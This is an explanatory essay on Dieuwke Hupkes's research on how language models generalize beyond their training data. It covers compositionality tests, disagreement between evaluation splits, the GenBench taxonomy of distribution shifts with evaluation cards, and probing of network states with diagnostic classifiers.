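# Dieuwke Hupkes on generalization and evaluation as grounds for trusting AI models

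## Why a high test score does not show that a model generalizes

Dieuwke Hupkes is a research scientist at Meta who studies how neural language models (programs that learn to process language from large numbers of examples) handle new inputs, and how to test this. She studied physics and astrophysics, then took a master's degree in logic and completed her doctorate at the University of Amsterdam in June 2020. In her dissertation, *Hierarchy and interpretability in neural models of language processing*, Hupkes (2020) asked whether such models can help explain how people process language. In *Lightening up the black box*, Proff (2020) contrasts that aim with the more usual one of building the best-performing system. In December 2020 Hupkes joined Facebook AI Research in Paris, now part of Meta. According to her homepage, she later led the pretraining evaluations for Llama 3, a family of Meta's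 language models. She also led GenBench, a project on testing generalization in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds such models.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli et al., 2022) defines generalization roughly as the ability to carry over representations, knowledge and strategies from past experience to new experience. What counts as new depends on the data distribution, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which correct outputs. Suppose a shop trains a model to sort customer emails into orders and complaints. The shop would usually test the model on a random tenth of the emails, set aside before training. This is an i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") test, because the training and test emails are sampled in the same way from the same pool. If the shop then opens a branch abroad, the new emails will mention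 different products and complaints, in different phrasing. This difference is called a distribution shift, and the score on the random tenth does not measure how well the model handles it.

### The argument

Hupkes's argument against relying on test scores alone has three premises, all from the introduction to the 2022 paper she wrote with nineteen co-authors.

The easiest premise to grant is that people use models on data unlike the training data. Hupkes and colleagues cite studies in which performance fell when the genre, the topic or the population of speakers changed. But the size of the difference varies. If the shop never opens the branch and its customers keep writing the same sort of email, the i.i.d. score remains good evidence, and the argument does not imply otherwise.

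The next premise is that i.i.d. tests do not measure behaviour under such a shift. A random split preserves every regularity in the data, including accidental ones, so a model that exploits an accidental one can score as well as a model that has learned the task. *Dieuwke Hupkes Generalization in LLMs and Beyond (2024)*, an attendee's notes on one of her keynotes, records an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models predicted that the second sentence followed whenever the two shared their words. This shortcut works on many ordinary pairs but fails on "the judge thanked the clerk" and "the clerk thanked the judge". The 2022 paper contrasts a series of such failures with the field's rapid progress on i.i.d. tests, where scores on GLUE, a popular suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release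 in 2018 to over 90 within a year. In the abstract of a talk, *The (un?)importance of Generalisation in NLP*, Hupkes says more mildly that i.i.d. performance may be less indicative of generalization than one might hope.

Researchers also disagree about what good generalization is. In the abstract of an undated talk at Stanford, Hupkes says the meaning of the word "generalization" seems obvious only "until you start to really think about it". The preface to the second GenBench workshop (2024) still lists as open questions what it means for a model to generalize well and how to evaluate it. If researchers agreed on which shifts mattered, developers could test on those and report the results next to the i.i.d. score. The five-axis taxonomy in the 2022 paper is an attempt to supply at least the vocabulary for such an agreement.

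A test score by itself therefore does not justify relying on a model in new conditions. The model may still succeed there, but the score gives little reason to expect it to.

How much this matters depends on what the model is for. In an undated interview with the University of Amsterdam from her doctoral years, Hupkes said that neural networks were very good at many things but did not do them the way humans do. She thought this was "perhaps not so much of a problem" from an applied perspective. She said it becomes a problem when people want networks to do human tasks, and that it also makes networks less useful as explanations of human language. A plausible reason for the first concern is that we predict people's behaviour partly by analogy with our own. We assume that someone who can reverse a list of five words can also reverse a list of six, but this may not hold for a network that found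 a different solution.

### Early evidence from an artificial task

The main early evidence is about this sort of list. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues studied compositional generalization, the ability to apply known rules to new combinations of known parts, in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019; published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020). They trained networks from scratch on roughly 85,000 short items. These networks are small by present standards, so their scores don't show what current models can do, but the design of the tests is still relevant.

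The group wanted a task that could be solved only by composition. Natural language tasks can't be relied on to meet that condition, so they built an artificial one, PCFG SET. Each input is a series of instructions for editing strings of letters, and the correct output is the edited string. There are ten instructions, which can nest to any depth. In `append swap F G H , repeat I J`, for example, `swap` exchanges the first and last letters of its string to give H G F, `repeat` writes its string twice to give I J I J, and `append` joins the two results to give H G F I J I J. The group tuned the grammar so that the items matched real English sentences in length and depth.

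They then split the idea of compositionality into five tests.

*Systematicity* is the ability to recombine known parts. To test it, the group chose four pairs of adjacent instructions, such as `swap repeat`, and removed every item containing any of these pairs from the training data. The networks still saw each instruction in other combinations during training, and were then tested on items that contained the removed pairs.

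*Productivity* is the ability to handle items longer than any in the training data. Training items had at most eight instructions, and test items had at least nine.

To test *substitutivity*, the group gave each of four instructions a synonym and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same when one name replaced the other. Both names were equally common in the easy version, but in the hard version the synonym appeared only in items with a single instruction.

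The *localism* test measures whether a network works out the small parts of an input before the large ones. The group gave the network the innermost part, replaced that part with the network's answer, and repeated this until one string remained. They then compared the result with the network's answer when it was given the whole input at once.

To test *overgeneralization*, the group gave a few combinations irregular answers, as English uses "went" instead of "goed", and recorded how often during training the network applied the general rule to them anyway. For example, `echo` doubles the last letter, so the rule gives C C B A for `reverse echo A B C`, but the group assigned it A B C C instead.

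The tests were run on an LSTM, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time; a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring symbols; and a Transformer, which relates all symbols to one another directly. Most later language models are based on the Transformer.

| Test | What the score counts | LSTM | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (i.i.d.) split | correct answers | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
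| Systematicity | correct answers | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Productivity | correct answers | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Substitutivity, both names common | matching answers | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Substitutivity, new name rare | matching answers | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Localism | matching answers | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Overgeneralization, at its peak | exceptions treated by the rule | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

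Only the first three rows are directly comparable, because the rows on substitutivity and localism show how often two answers agree, whether or not either is right. The group reads a high figure in the last row as a sign that the network had learned the rule, rather than as a failure, though a good learner should eventually master the exceptions too.

The Transformer's fall from 0.92 to 0.72 to 0.50 most clearly illustrates Hupkes's second premise. Part of the last drop could occur because long items are harder. But on items with the same number of instructions, the Transformer did worse than it had when its training data included items that long, so difficulty does not fully explain the drop.

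For systematicity and productivity, the group had to train new networks on the rearranged data, so the network that scored 0.72 is not the one that scored 0.92. Those rows show that a kind of network can reach a high i.i.d. score without reliably learning to recombine parts, but they don't show that the high-scoring network itself fails. The localism test does show this, because it runs on networks trained in the ordinary way. Their training items never applied an instruction to a string of more than five letters. A network might correctly answer `reverse echo A B C D E` and yet fail on `reverse A B C D E E`, although the answer to both is E E D C B A. The LSTM's accuracy fell to zero as soon as the string passed five letters, while the other two architectures kept some accuracy on slightly longer strings. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned separate procedures for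 different lengths and for frequent combinations of instructions. Such procedures still work on the i.i.d. test, because lengths and combinations the network has not met rarely occur there.

The group trained each kind of network three times, using settings from earlier work without searching for better ones. They state explicitly that the results are not a general assessment of LSTMs, convolutional networks or Transformers. These limits weaken any ranking of the three, but they matter less for the argument about i.i.d. scores, which requires only some cases where a model scores well without learning the intended solution.

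### Tests of the same ability that disagree

Researchers could replace the random split with a compositional one and report that score as the model's generalization, but this works only if different compositional tests give roughly the same results. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (Sun, Williams and Hupkes, 2023) examines whether they do.

They compared six modelling approaches: two LSTMs, a Transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained models BART and T5, and a system built specifically for compositional tasks. The task in all four datasets is to turn a sentence or command into a formal output, such as a database query or a sequence of actions. SCAN and COGS are artificial, while GeoQuery and Spider consist of questions that people wrote. Each dataset has several splits into training and test data, 18 in all. Some splits are random, but most are designed to test composition.

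For every pair of splits they computed the *concurrence*, the correlation between the models' scores on one and their scores on the other. They used Kendall's τ, which looks at each pair of models and asks whether both splits put the two in the same order. With no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1. The average over the 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, so two splits agreed on which of two models was better about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Random variation between training runs cannot explain the low agreement, since a split compared with itself across runs averaged 0.76. Only 10 of the 153 pairs reached 0.7, the paper's threshold for high agreement.

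BART and the bidirectional LSTM both scored over 99% on the random splits of SCAN and COGS, so the i.i.d. tests could not distinguish them. On the compositional split of COGS, BART scored 78.6% and the LSTM 14.8%. On one of SCAN's compositional splits, the LSTM did better, with 12.2% to BART's 0.4%. Which of the two appears to generalize better therefore depends on the dataset.

Sun and colleagues examined whether agreement is low because the splits test different kinds of composition, and found that this explains less than one would expect. Splits of different datasets made by the same method agreed at 0.32 on average, slightly less than splits of the same dataset made by different methods, at 0.38. All four datasets have a split that trains on short items and tests on long ones, and the average agreement among those splits was 0.16. Agreement was higher among the splits of the two human-written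 datasets, at 0.54, but still well short of the bar. Sun and colleagues also replaced words with invented ones. The pretrained models' scores dropped sharply, while those of the models trained from scratch did not, which suggests that part of the pretrained models' apparent skill depended on familiar words.

Rankings of only six models are coarse, and many SCAN scores are close to zero, where order means little. Very easy or very hard splits do not seem to drive the result, since a check found no relation between average score and agreement (a correlation of 0.026). Several of the highest agreements were between a random split and a compositional one, which is awkward for a simple version of Hupkes's argument. For instance, the random split of GeoQuery ranked the models much as a compositional split of Spider did, with an agreement of 0.84. So an i.i.d. score sometimes predicts the order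 of models under a shift, but a user can't tell from the score alone when it does.

If generalization were one quantity, good tests of it would agree, apart from noise. The low agreement allows two readings. Some of the tests may be poor, which is the worry Sun and colleagues stress when they call for clearer definitions and stricter checks on what a test measures. Or generalization may be several abilities. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, lean towards a version of the second reading. Within COGS alone, they contrast a task on which models generally succeeded with one on which, when they wrote, no model had made headway, and they argue that the gap reflects deep properties of the tasks. On either reading, a claim such as "this model generalizes well" is incomplete without specifying which data the model generalizes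 from and which data it generalizes to.

### The objection from natural language

A more basic objection is that these tests hold models to the wrong standard. In PCFG SET, as in arithmetic, the meaning of a part never depends on its surroundings, so 3 + 5 is 8 in any sum. But in English, "dates" means one thing next to "bananas" and another next to "wedding", and the meaning of "raining cats and dogs" doesn't follow from the meanings of its words. A model that treated language as strictly compositional would translate badly, so failing a strict test might be a sign of competence.

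Hupkes accepts much of this. The 2019 paper already warned against reading its five tests as a specification of what models should do, and *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language* (Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes, 2021) starts from the same objection. It distinguishes local compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase depends only on its own parts, from global compositionality, in which it may also depend on the rest of the sentence. Natural language needs both, and a competent model has to apply each in the right cases.

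To test whether models generalize, Hupkes and her colleagues trained Transformers to translate English into Dutch, using up to 69 million sentence pairs of ordinary text. Because a sentence has many correct translations, they measured consistency, meaning whether the translation of one part stays the same when an unrelated part changes. The translations were often inconsistent. When two sentences were joined by "and", changing a noun in one altered the translation of the other. Replacing "doughnut" with "donut" changed words elsewhere in the translation, and the models occasionally translated the snack as "ezel", Dutch for donkey. With idioms, the models made the opposite error of treating words too independently. Early in training they translated idioms word for word, and they learned the idiomatic translations only later. Models trained on less data kept more of the literal translations.

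Two inconsistent translations can both be correct, because a sentence can often be translated in more than one way. Hupkes and her co-authors checked 900 inconsistent pairs by hand. In the systematicity test, 40% of the inconsistencies involved an error in one of the two translations, 38% were rephrasings in which neither was better, 16% came from real ambiguity in the English, and 6% were matters of formatting. A test that counted every inconsistency as a failure would have overstated the problem considerably. But 40% is still substantial, and errors made up a larger share of the inconsistencies for the models with less training data.

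Dankers and colleagues also take the harmless rephrasings seriously. They looked for a reason behind them, such as American spelling prompting a different tone, and found no evidence of one. A translation that switches from "atleet" (athlete) to "sporter" (sportsman) because of a distant, unrelated word may be good Dutch, but a user could not have predicted the change from the input.

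## Saying which distribution shift a test involves

Researchers need shared terms to describe which data a model generalizes from and which data it generalizes to. Hupkes and colleagues proposed a taxonomy of such terms in their 2022 preprint, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of it in October 2023. The taxonomy was the first product of GenBench and was joint work. The University of Amsterdam (2023) calls Mario Giulianelli the lead author in its announcement of the published version.

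The taxonomy has five axes: motivation, type of generalization, type of shift, source of the shift, and where the shift occurs in the training pipeline. A researcher describes a test by choosing a value for each axis.

The motivation axis covers the reason for running the test. Researchers with a *practical* motivation want to know where they can use a model or how to improve it. Those with a *cognitive* motivation want to see whether a model generalizes as people do, or to get new hypotheses about human cognition from how models behave. Those with an *intrinsic* motivation check whether a model learned the task the way its developers intended. Those with a *fairness* motivation ask, for instance, whether a model works as well for speakers of a minority dialect as for everyone else. Hupkes and colleagues also connect fairness with efficiency, because communities with little data and computing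 power can use a model that needs little of either.

The motivation for a test affects what its result means. If a network fails to edit strings of letters correctly, that is evidence about whether it learned a rule, but weak evidence about whether it can sort a shop's emails.

The next axis covers six types of generalization:

- *Compositional*: the type that the PCFG SET tests measure.
- *Structural*: producing or recognizing correct grammatical forms, whether or not the model can interpret them. Forming the plural of an invented noun is an example.
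- *Across tasks*: for instance, from predicting the next word to answering questions.
- *Across languages*: for instance, learning a task from English examples and doing it in Japanese.
- *Across domains*: moving between kinds of text, such as government documents and telephone calls, or between texts from different periods.
- *Robustness*: ignoring accidental regularities in the training data. In some inference datasets, models could often give the right answer from the second sentence alone, partly because negation was a clue that the two sentences contradicted each other.

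### The types of shift

Shift type is the most formal axis. Let x be an input, such as the text of a review, and y the correct output, such as "positive". The data distribution is then a product of two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x).

The first part, p(x), is how often each input occurs. The second, p(y|x), is how likely each output is to be correct for a given input, so it describes the task. In an i.i.d. test, both are the same in the training and test data. Changing one part or both gives three types of shift.

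In a *covariate shift*, p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not. The model receives different texts, but any given text would still have the same label.

In a *label shift*, p(y|x) changes and p(x) does not. Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Testing a model directly on such a shift is hard, because when the same input has contradictory labels in the training and test data, it is unclear which answer would count as good generalization. Developers usually train the model further on the new data, or add a note to the input that identifies its domain. The note makes the inputs differ, which turns the label shift into a covariate shift.

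In a *full shift*, both parts change. A change of language can be a covariate shift or a full shift, depending on the task. A French review and its English translation should get the same sentiment label, but for a model that predicts the next word, the correct outputs change along with the inputs.

Hupkes and colleagues use the label *assumed shift* when researchers say they are testing generalization but neither check how the test data differ from the training data nor rely on earlier work that did. It is not a further mathematical possibility. The label *multiple shifts* covers experiments with shifts at more than one stage of training.

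As an invented example, suppose that a classifier sorts reviews into positive and negative, and that it is right on 90% of short reviews and 60% of long ones. If 80% of the reviews are short, in the test data as in the training data, it scores

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%.

If the test data have the reverse mix, it scores

0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

This is a covariate shift if each review would still get the same label. The score falls by 18 points even though the model is as good at each kind of review as before. If the reviews also changed from software to mascara, some labels would change too, making this a full shift.

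In their taxonomy, Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" to mean a change in p(y|x), which they mention others call concept shift. In machine learning, the term usually means a change in p(y), the overall frequency of each output, while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs that go with each output, stays the same.

The difference can change how one classifies a case. Suppose that 20% of a shop's emails are complaints and the rest are orders, and that the question "where is my parcel?" appears in 30% of complaints and 10% of orders. The probability that an email with this question is a complaint is

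(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.14 ≈ 43%.

Now a bad week at the warehouse raises complaints to half of all emails, while the wording of complaints and of orders stays the same. The probability that an email with the question is a complaint becomes 0.15 / 0.20 = 75%, and the share of emails with the question rises from 14% to 20%. This is commonly called a label shift, but in the taxonomy it is a full shift because both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed. Readers comparing results across papers therefore have to check which definition each paper uses.

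### Where the shift comes from and where it occurs

The source axis classifies shifts by how researchers obtained the differing data. A *naturally occurring* shift is a difference between collections of real text that nobody rearranged, such as news from two different decades. With *partitioned natural* data, the texts are real but researchers split them in an unusual way, for example by putting all the long sentences in the test set. In a *generated shift*, one side of the shift is real and researchers construct the other, for example by writing sentence pairs on which the word-overlap shortcut fails. With *fully generated* data, such as PCFG SET, both sides are artificial.

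Hupkes and colleagues express this with a property τ of each item, such as its length, and a rule f that uses τ to decide which items go into which set:

p(x_test, y_test) = p(x_base, y_base | f_test(τ) = true),

where "base" means all the data in the experiment. With naturally occurring shifts, researchers control neither the data nor the rule. With partitioned data they control the rule, and with fully generated data they control both. More control makes it easier to tell why a model failed, but it usually takes the test further from the inputs that users will supply. The formula also explains why splits by length produce covariate shifts. If τ depends only on the input, selecting items by τ cannot change which label goes with a given input.

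The last axis, the *locus*, is the place in the training pipeline where the shift occurs. Developers usually pretrain a language model on a large general collection of text, and often then finetune it, meaning that they train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The taxonomy has four basic loci:

- *train–test*, for a model with a single stage of training;
- *finetune train–test*, between the finetuning data and the test data;
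- *pretrain–train*, between the pretraining and finetuning data, when the final test is i.i.d.;
- *pretrain–test*, when researchers test a pretrained model directly, for instance by giving it a question as a prompt.

The GenBench website lists a fifth value, "multiple loci", for experiments with shifts between all the stages. The locus determines which part of the pipeline a failure is evidence about. For example, a poor result on a finetune train–test shift may come from the finetuning, so it doesn't necessarily show that the pretraining was inadequate.

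### An evaluation card for a published study

Hupkes and colleagues want authors to report these choices by marking each experiment on an *evaluation card*, a small grid of the five axes. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (Züfle, Dankers and Titov, 2023), a study of hate speech detection, includes such a card.

They finetuned a language model on labelled social media posts and extracted its internal representation of each post, a long list of numbers. They then grouped posts with similar representations and moved whole groups into the test set. In the harder version, the test groups were close together and far from the rest. They then finetuned models on the remaining posts and evaluated them on the test set.

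On posts from Reddit, the models' F1 score for hate speech was about 82% with a random split and mostly between 0 and 25% with the harder split. F1 combines the share of hateful posts a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. Züfle and colleagues used a second dataset, with posts from Twitter and Gab, to check whether the harder split left training posts that were too poor to learn from. They tested the models trained on that split on a random sample they had set aside, and the models did about as well as those with ordinary training data. So these models had normal i.i.d. scores and still failed badly on one region of the data, which is the situation Hupkes warns about.

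Züfle and colleagues chose the values in the middle column of this table. The right-hand column connects each with the design of the study.

| Axis | Value on the card | Feature of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | intrinsic | looks for weaknesses that random splits do not reveal |
| Generalization type | robustness | same task and same dataset on both sides of the split |
| Shift type | covariate | different posts, with labels from the same annotation |
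| Shift source | partitioned natural | real posts, in a split that the researchers designed |
| Shift locus | finetune train–test | the split divides the finetuning data |

They also kept the proportion of each class equal in the training and test sets, so a change in p(y) cannot explain the drop. The card has no box for this control, although it matters a lot for interpreting the result.

Someone else might have filled in the card differently. The study compares four pretrained models, one of which had extra pretraining on abusive Reddit posts. Hupkes and colleagues say in the preprint that they mark experiments with such comparisons as having multiple loci. They also acknowledge that the right category for a study is sometimes debatable, and that in practice researchers usually can't measure the true difference between two natural distributions.

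### What the literature review found

Hupkes and colleagues then used the taxonomy to review the field. They searched the ACL Anthology, a large archive of NLP papers, for titles and abstracts containing "generalization" or "generalize" in either spelling. They removed papers that used the word in another sense, tested only on random splits, or combined different kinds of data, such as text and images. One annotator labelled each paper on all five axes and a second checked the labels. If the two could not agree, they brought in a third.

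The preprint covers 449 papers with 619 experiments. The published version covers more than 700 experiments, according to the University of Amsterdam. The findings below are from the preprint.

The vast majority of the experiments involve covariate shifts. Hupkes and colleagues partly expected this, since current methods handle covariate shifts more easily and such shifts can occur between any two stages of training. They were more surprised by the number of assumed shifts, whose share had grown over the previous five years. They call this growth a move in the wrong direction. Most assumed shifts occur when researchers test a pretrained model directly, probably because training datasets have become very large and are often secret.

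Over 30% of the experiments test generalization across domains, the most common type. Structural generalization and generalization across languages are the least common. Only 3% of the experiments are motivated by fairness. Hupkes and colleagues note that their search may have missed some work on fairness and on multiple languages, because those papers often use other words, such as "transfer". The 3% is therefore better evidence about papers that call their subject generalization than about fairness research as a whole.

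Almost half of the experiments use naturally occurring shifts, and 11% use fully generated data. Most experiments involve a shift between training or finetuning data and test data. Few cover all stages of a model's training, though the share that do has grown.

The review also found that experiments often do not match their stated motivation. Researchers most often give practical reasons for studying compositional generalization, yet they mostly study it with fully generated data. More than 20% of practically motivated experiments use either fully generated data or natural data with an artificial split. Hupkes and colleagues ask how much can be learned from such experiments about models in real use. The problem seems worse for generated data, since artificially split natural data still consists of texts that people wrote.

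The review left out papers that used only random splits, so it cannot show how common i.i.d. testing is compared with other kinds of testing.

Hupkes and colleagues recommend that researchers state their motivation and check that the experiment fits it. They say researchers should also do more work on fairness and on languages other than English, test generalization across all stages of training, and compare results from different kinds of experiment, as Sun and colleagues did with their 18 splits. In the preprint, Hupkes and colleagues suggest learning from experiments on people when outsiders can't inspect a model's training data, since psychologists can't control what an adult has read or heard before a test either.

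In the preprint, Hupkes and colleagues also raise the objection that complex forms of generalization might be unnecessary. If a model's training data include an enormous amount of English, most practical uses in English might be close to i.i.d. They don't judge whether this is true, but they want researchers who believe it of their own application to say so and explain why.

### How widely researchers have taken it up

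GenBench held workshops at EMNLP, a major NLP conference, in Singapore in December 2023 and in Miami in November 2024. Researchers can use its website to make cards and to add papers to the review. In November 2023 the University of Amsterdam said that a leaderboard for generalization would appear there "soon". The site's front page, where the latest news is from July 2024, does not mention one.

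The card by Züfle and colleagues shows that the format works for a real study. It is weak evidence that use of the cards has spread, because one of those colleagues, Dankers, also co-wrote the taxonomy.

Generalization was the theme of the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The description of ACL's *Panel on the Generalization of NLP Models* (2025) calls generalization crucial for ensuring that models "behave robustly, reliably, and fairly" on data unlike their training data. The preprint uses the same three adverbs in a nearly identical sentence. Hupkes was not on the panel. Eduard Hovy moderated it, and the panelists were Mirella Lapata, Dan Roth and Yue Zhang.

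According to the preprint, some researchers are concerned that models behave robustly, reliably and fairly, while others think models should behave like humans. The panel description merges the two and says models in real applications should emulate human behaviour. If its writers took the wording from the preprint, as seems likely, they dropped the distinction between practical and cognitive motivations. So the panel is good evidence that the field now considers the subject important, but not that it has adopted the taxonomy.

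### What the name of a shift leaves out

Users still can't tell from a correctly completed card whether a shift matters to them. In the reviews example, the change that lowers the score from 84% to 66% is a covariate shift, but so is a change to short reviews only, which raises the score to 90%. The label also covers very different changes in published work. *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts* (2023) withholds topics such as nuclear energy, domains such as social media, and languages such as French, and treats all three as covariate shifts.

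Hupkes and colleagues recognize this limitation. They write that shifts of the same type can differ greatly in size, and that a future version of the taxonomy could include how hard a shift is to generalize to. Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, describe ways to measure the size. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For the reversed mix of short and long reviews, it is

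0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.2) = 1.2 bits.

But a larger shift is not necessarily harder for a model. If the classifier were equally accurate on short and long reviews, the divergence would still be 1.2 bits, but the score would not change. Züfle and colleagues found that in their Twitter and Gab dataset, a Kullback–Leibler measure of the shift between the two sources had almost no correlation with the drop in score (0.05). Drops in that dataset tended to be smaller when training and test posts shared more vocabulary (a correlation of −0.51), but they found no significant relation in the Reddit data.

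Ilievski and colleagues study a broader question than Hupkes does, which is how people and machines can work together when they generalize differently. They distinguish generalization as a process (forming a rule from examples), as a product (the rule itself) and as an operator (applying the rule to new cases). The GenBench taxonomy mainly covers the last. Ilievski and colleagues also judge models against human expectations. A model *undergeneralizes* if a small change in the input, such as a different camera angle, greatly changes its behaviour, and it *overgeneralizes* if it ignores a difference that matters and gives a confident wrong answer.

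They also ask when a model should generalize at all. It should recognize a vase of an unfamiliar shape, but it should simply remember that Paris is the capital of France. The GenBench taxonomy assumes generalization is desirable, so it doesn't cover this question. But Ilievski and colleagues offer no standard way to record what an experiment tested, so their framework complements the cards more than it competes with them.

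To know which shifts will matter in use, one needs to know how the model will be used. A shop that expects 80% of its future reviews to be long could predict the classifier's score of 66% from its accuracy on long and short reviews, without running a new test, as long as those two accuracies stay the same. The shop would need a forecast of its inputs and a score for each relevant group, and the card contains neither. The shop can still learn from the card that nobody has tested the model on, say, another language.

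The shop would also have to know to look at length. Züfle and colleagues examined sentence length, rare words, hate keywords and several other properties, and none clearly predicted the drop in both of their datasets. So a developer could report scores by length, topic and source and still miss the group of inputs on which the model fails. Züfle and colleagues also advise against treating their splits as representative of real use, where they expect models to do better.

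## What probing a network's internal states can show

During her doctorate, Hupkes looked inside networks to find out how they arrive at their answers. According to Proff's profile, researchers can learn about people from a network only if it resembles the brain in some way, it can process language, and they can interpret what it does. Hupkes concentrated on interpretation.

Research that probes a network's internal states can support claims of different strength. The weakest is that the states contain some piece of information. A stronger claim is that the network uses that information to produce its answers, and an even stronger one is that it has a general ability, such as a command of grammar.

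### Two ways to do the same sum

In *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema trained small networks to solve arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. Like LSTMs, these networks were recurrent, meaning they update an internal state after each symbol. The most successful type, the gated recurrent unit, had a state of only 15 values. The training expressions contained one, two, four, five or seven numbers. Most of the 20 gated recurrent networks also did well on other lengths, though their errors grew slowly as expressions got longer.

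So these networks had found a method that generalizes, but it wasn't clear which. The group wrote down two candidates. In the *recursive* strategy, the network works out each bracket separately and sets the earlier result aside until the bracket closes. In the *cumulative* strategy, it keeps one running total and adds or subtracts each number on arrival, reversing the sign where a minus stands before the bracket. For 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the two strategies go as follows:

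| After reading | Recursive: result in the current bracket | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| 3 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 7 | −1 + 7 = 6 | 6 − 7 = −1 |
| the last bracket | 5 − 6 = −1 | −1 |

Both strategies give the right answer, so we can't tell from a correct answer which one the network followed. But they require different intermediate values. The group ran the best network on many expressions and recorded its state after each symbol. They labelled each state with the value that one strategy would produce at that point, and trained a separate model, the *diagnostic classifier* (or probe), to predict the label from the state. They then did the same for the other strategy. They chose a linear classifier, which could only take a weighted sum of the state's 15 values, so that it would read information out of the network without doing complex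 computation itself.

On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers, the classifier's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the cumulative values and at 0.52 with the recursive ones. Another classifier correctly predicted whether the network should currently be adding or subtracting 93% of the time for expressions of that length.

The match with the cumulative strategy is only approximate. The classifier did poorly when the brackets open further and further to the right, as in 5 − (2 − (3 + 7)), although the strategy should be easiest there because the network never has to return to an earlier sign. It did very well on expressions like ((5 − 2) − 3) + 7, but both strategies predict the same values for those (5, 3, 0, 7), so the good fit doesn't favour either. The evidence for the cumulative strategy therefore comes mainly from the mixed expressions. The values read from the network also changed smoothly,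 whereas both strategies predict jumps. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy and that a more gradual version would describe it better.

They had also plotted the 15 values. Two of the values changed sharply whenever the network had to switch between adding and subtracting, but one had almost no weight in the layer that produces the answer. It may have affected the answer indirectly, through later states. Still, it illustrates that a network can contain information that has no obvious effect on its output.

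### When the classifier learns the task

Even if a network's states only identify the input words, a probe (a classifier trained on those states) could still learn a grammatical task from them, given enough capacity and training data. Its high accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned, not what the network had. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word in the vocabulary a random label and using that label for every occurrence of the word. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorized them. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

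Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The extra layer hardly helped with parts of speech, but it let the probe memorize most of the random labels. As a baseline, they also probed a network whose layers for combining words had received no training. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned from context.

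Researchers also disagree about the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts that probes need controlled baselines but objects that random labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by memorizing each word's label. Low selectivity therefore shows that a probe could have memorized its answers, but not that it did so on the real task.

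The arithmetic experiment withstands the objection fairly well. A classifier powerful enough to do the arithmetic itself should have found the recursive values as easily as the cumulative ones, and it didn't. Hupkes and colleagues also warned that a more complex classifier might infer features that the network does not use. But even a perfectly selective probe shows only that the information is present in the network's states. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change those states and see whether the answers change.

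### Changing the states

*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018), which Hupkes co-wrote, used probing to study subject-verb agreement. To continue "the boys near the car" with "greet" rather than "greets", a model has to retain the information that "boys" is plural after processing "car". The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict whether the main verb was singular or plural from the states of an existing LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units.

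Classifiers that used the second layer's memory cells were right 91% of the time on sentences where the model favoured the correct verb and 65% of the time where it favoured the wrong one, compared with 50% by chance. The group then trained a separate classifier for each position in the sentence. In sentences the model got wrong, grammatical number was already harder to detect at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared.

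They therefore intervened when the model reached the subject. They compared the classifier's prediction with the correct grammatical number, shifted the model's states slightly to reduce the classifier's error, and let the model process the rest of the sentence as usual. The model's accuracy in choosing the verb form rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the model had slightly favoured "suggest", but with the intervention it clearly favoured "suggests". Its predictions for other words hardly changed.

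The test set has only 41 ordinary sentences, so the first gain amounts to three more correct answers. The gain of 18 correct answers on the 369 nonsense sentences is better evidence. The researchers supplied the right answer themselves, so the higher scores don't measure what the model can do alone, but they do support the claim that the model uses the information. If the classifier had found a pattern the model didn't use, shifting the states along it should not have improved the choice of a verb several words later.

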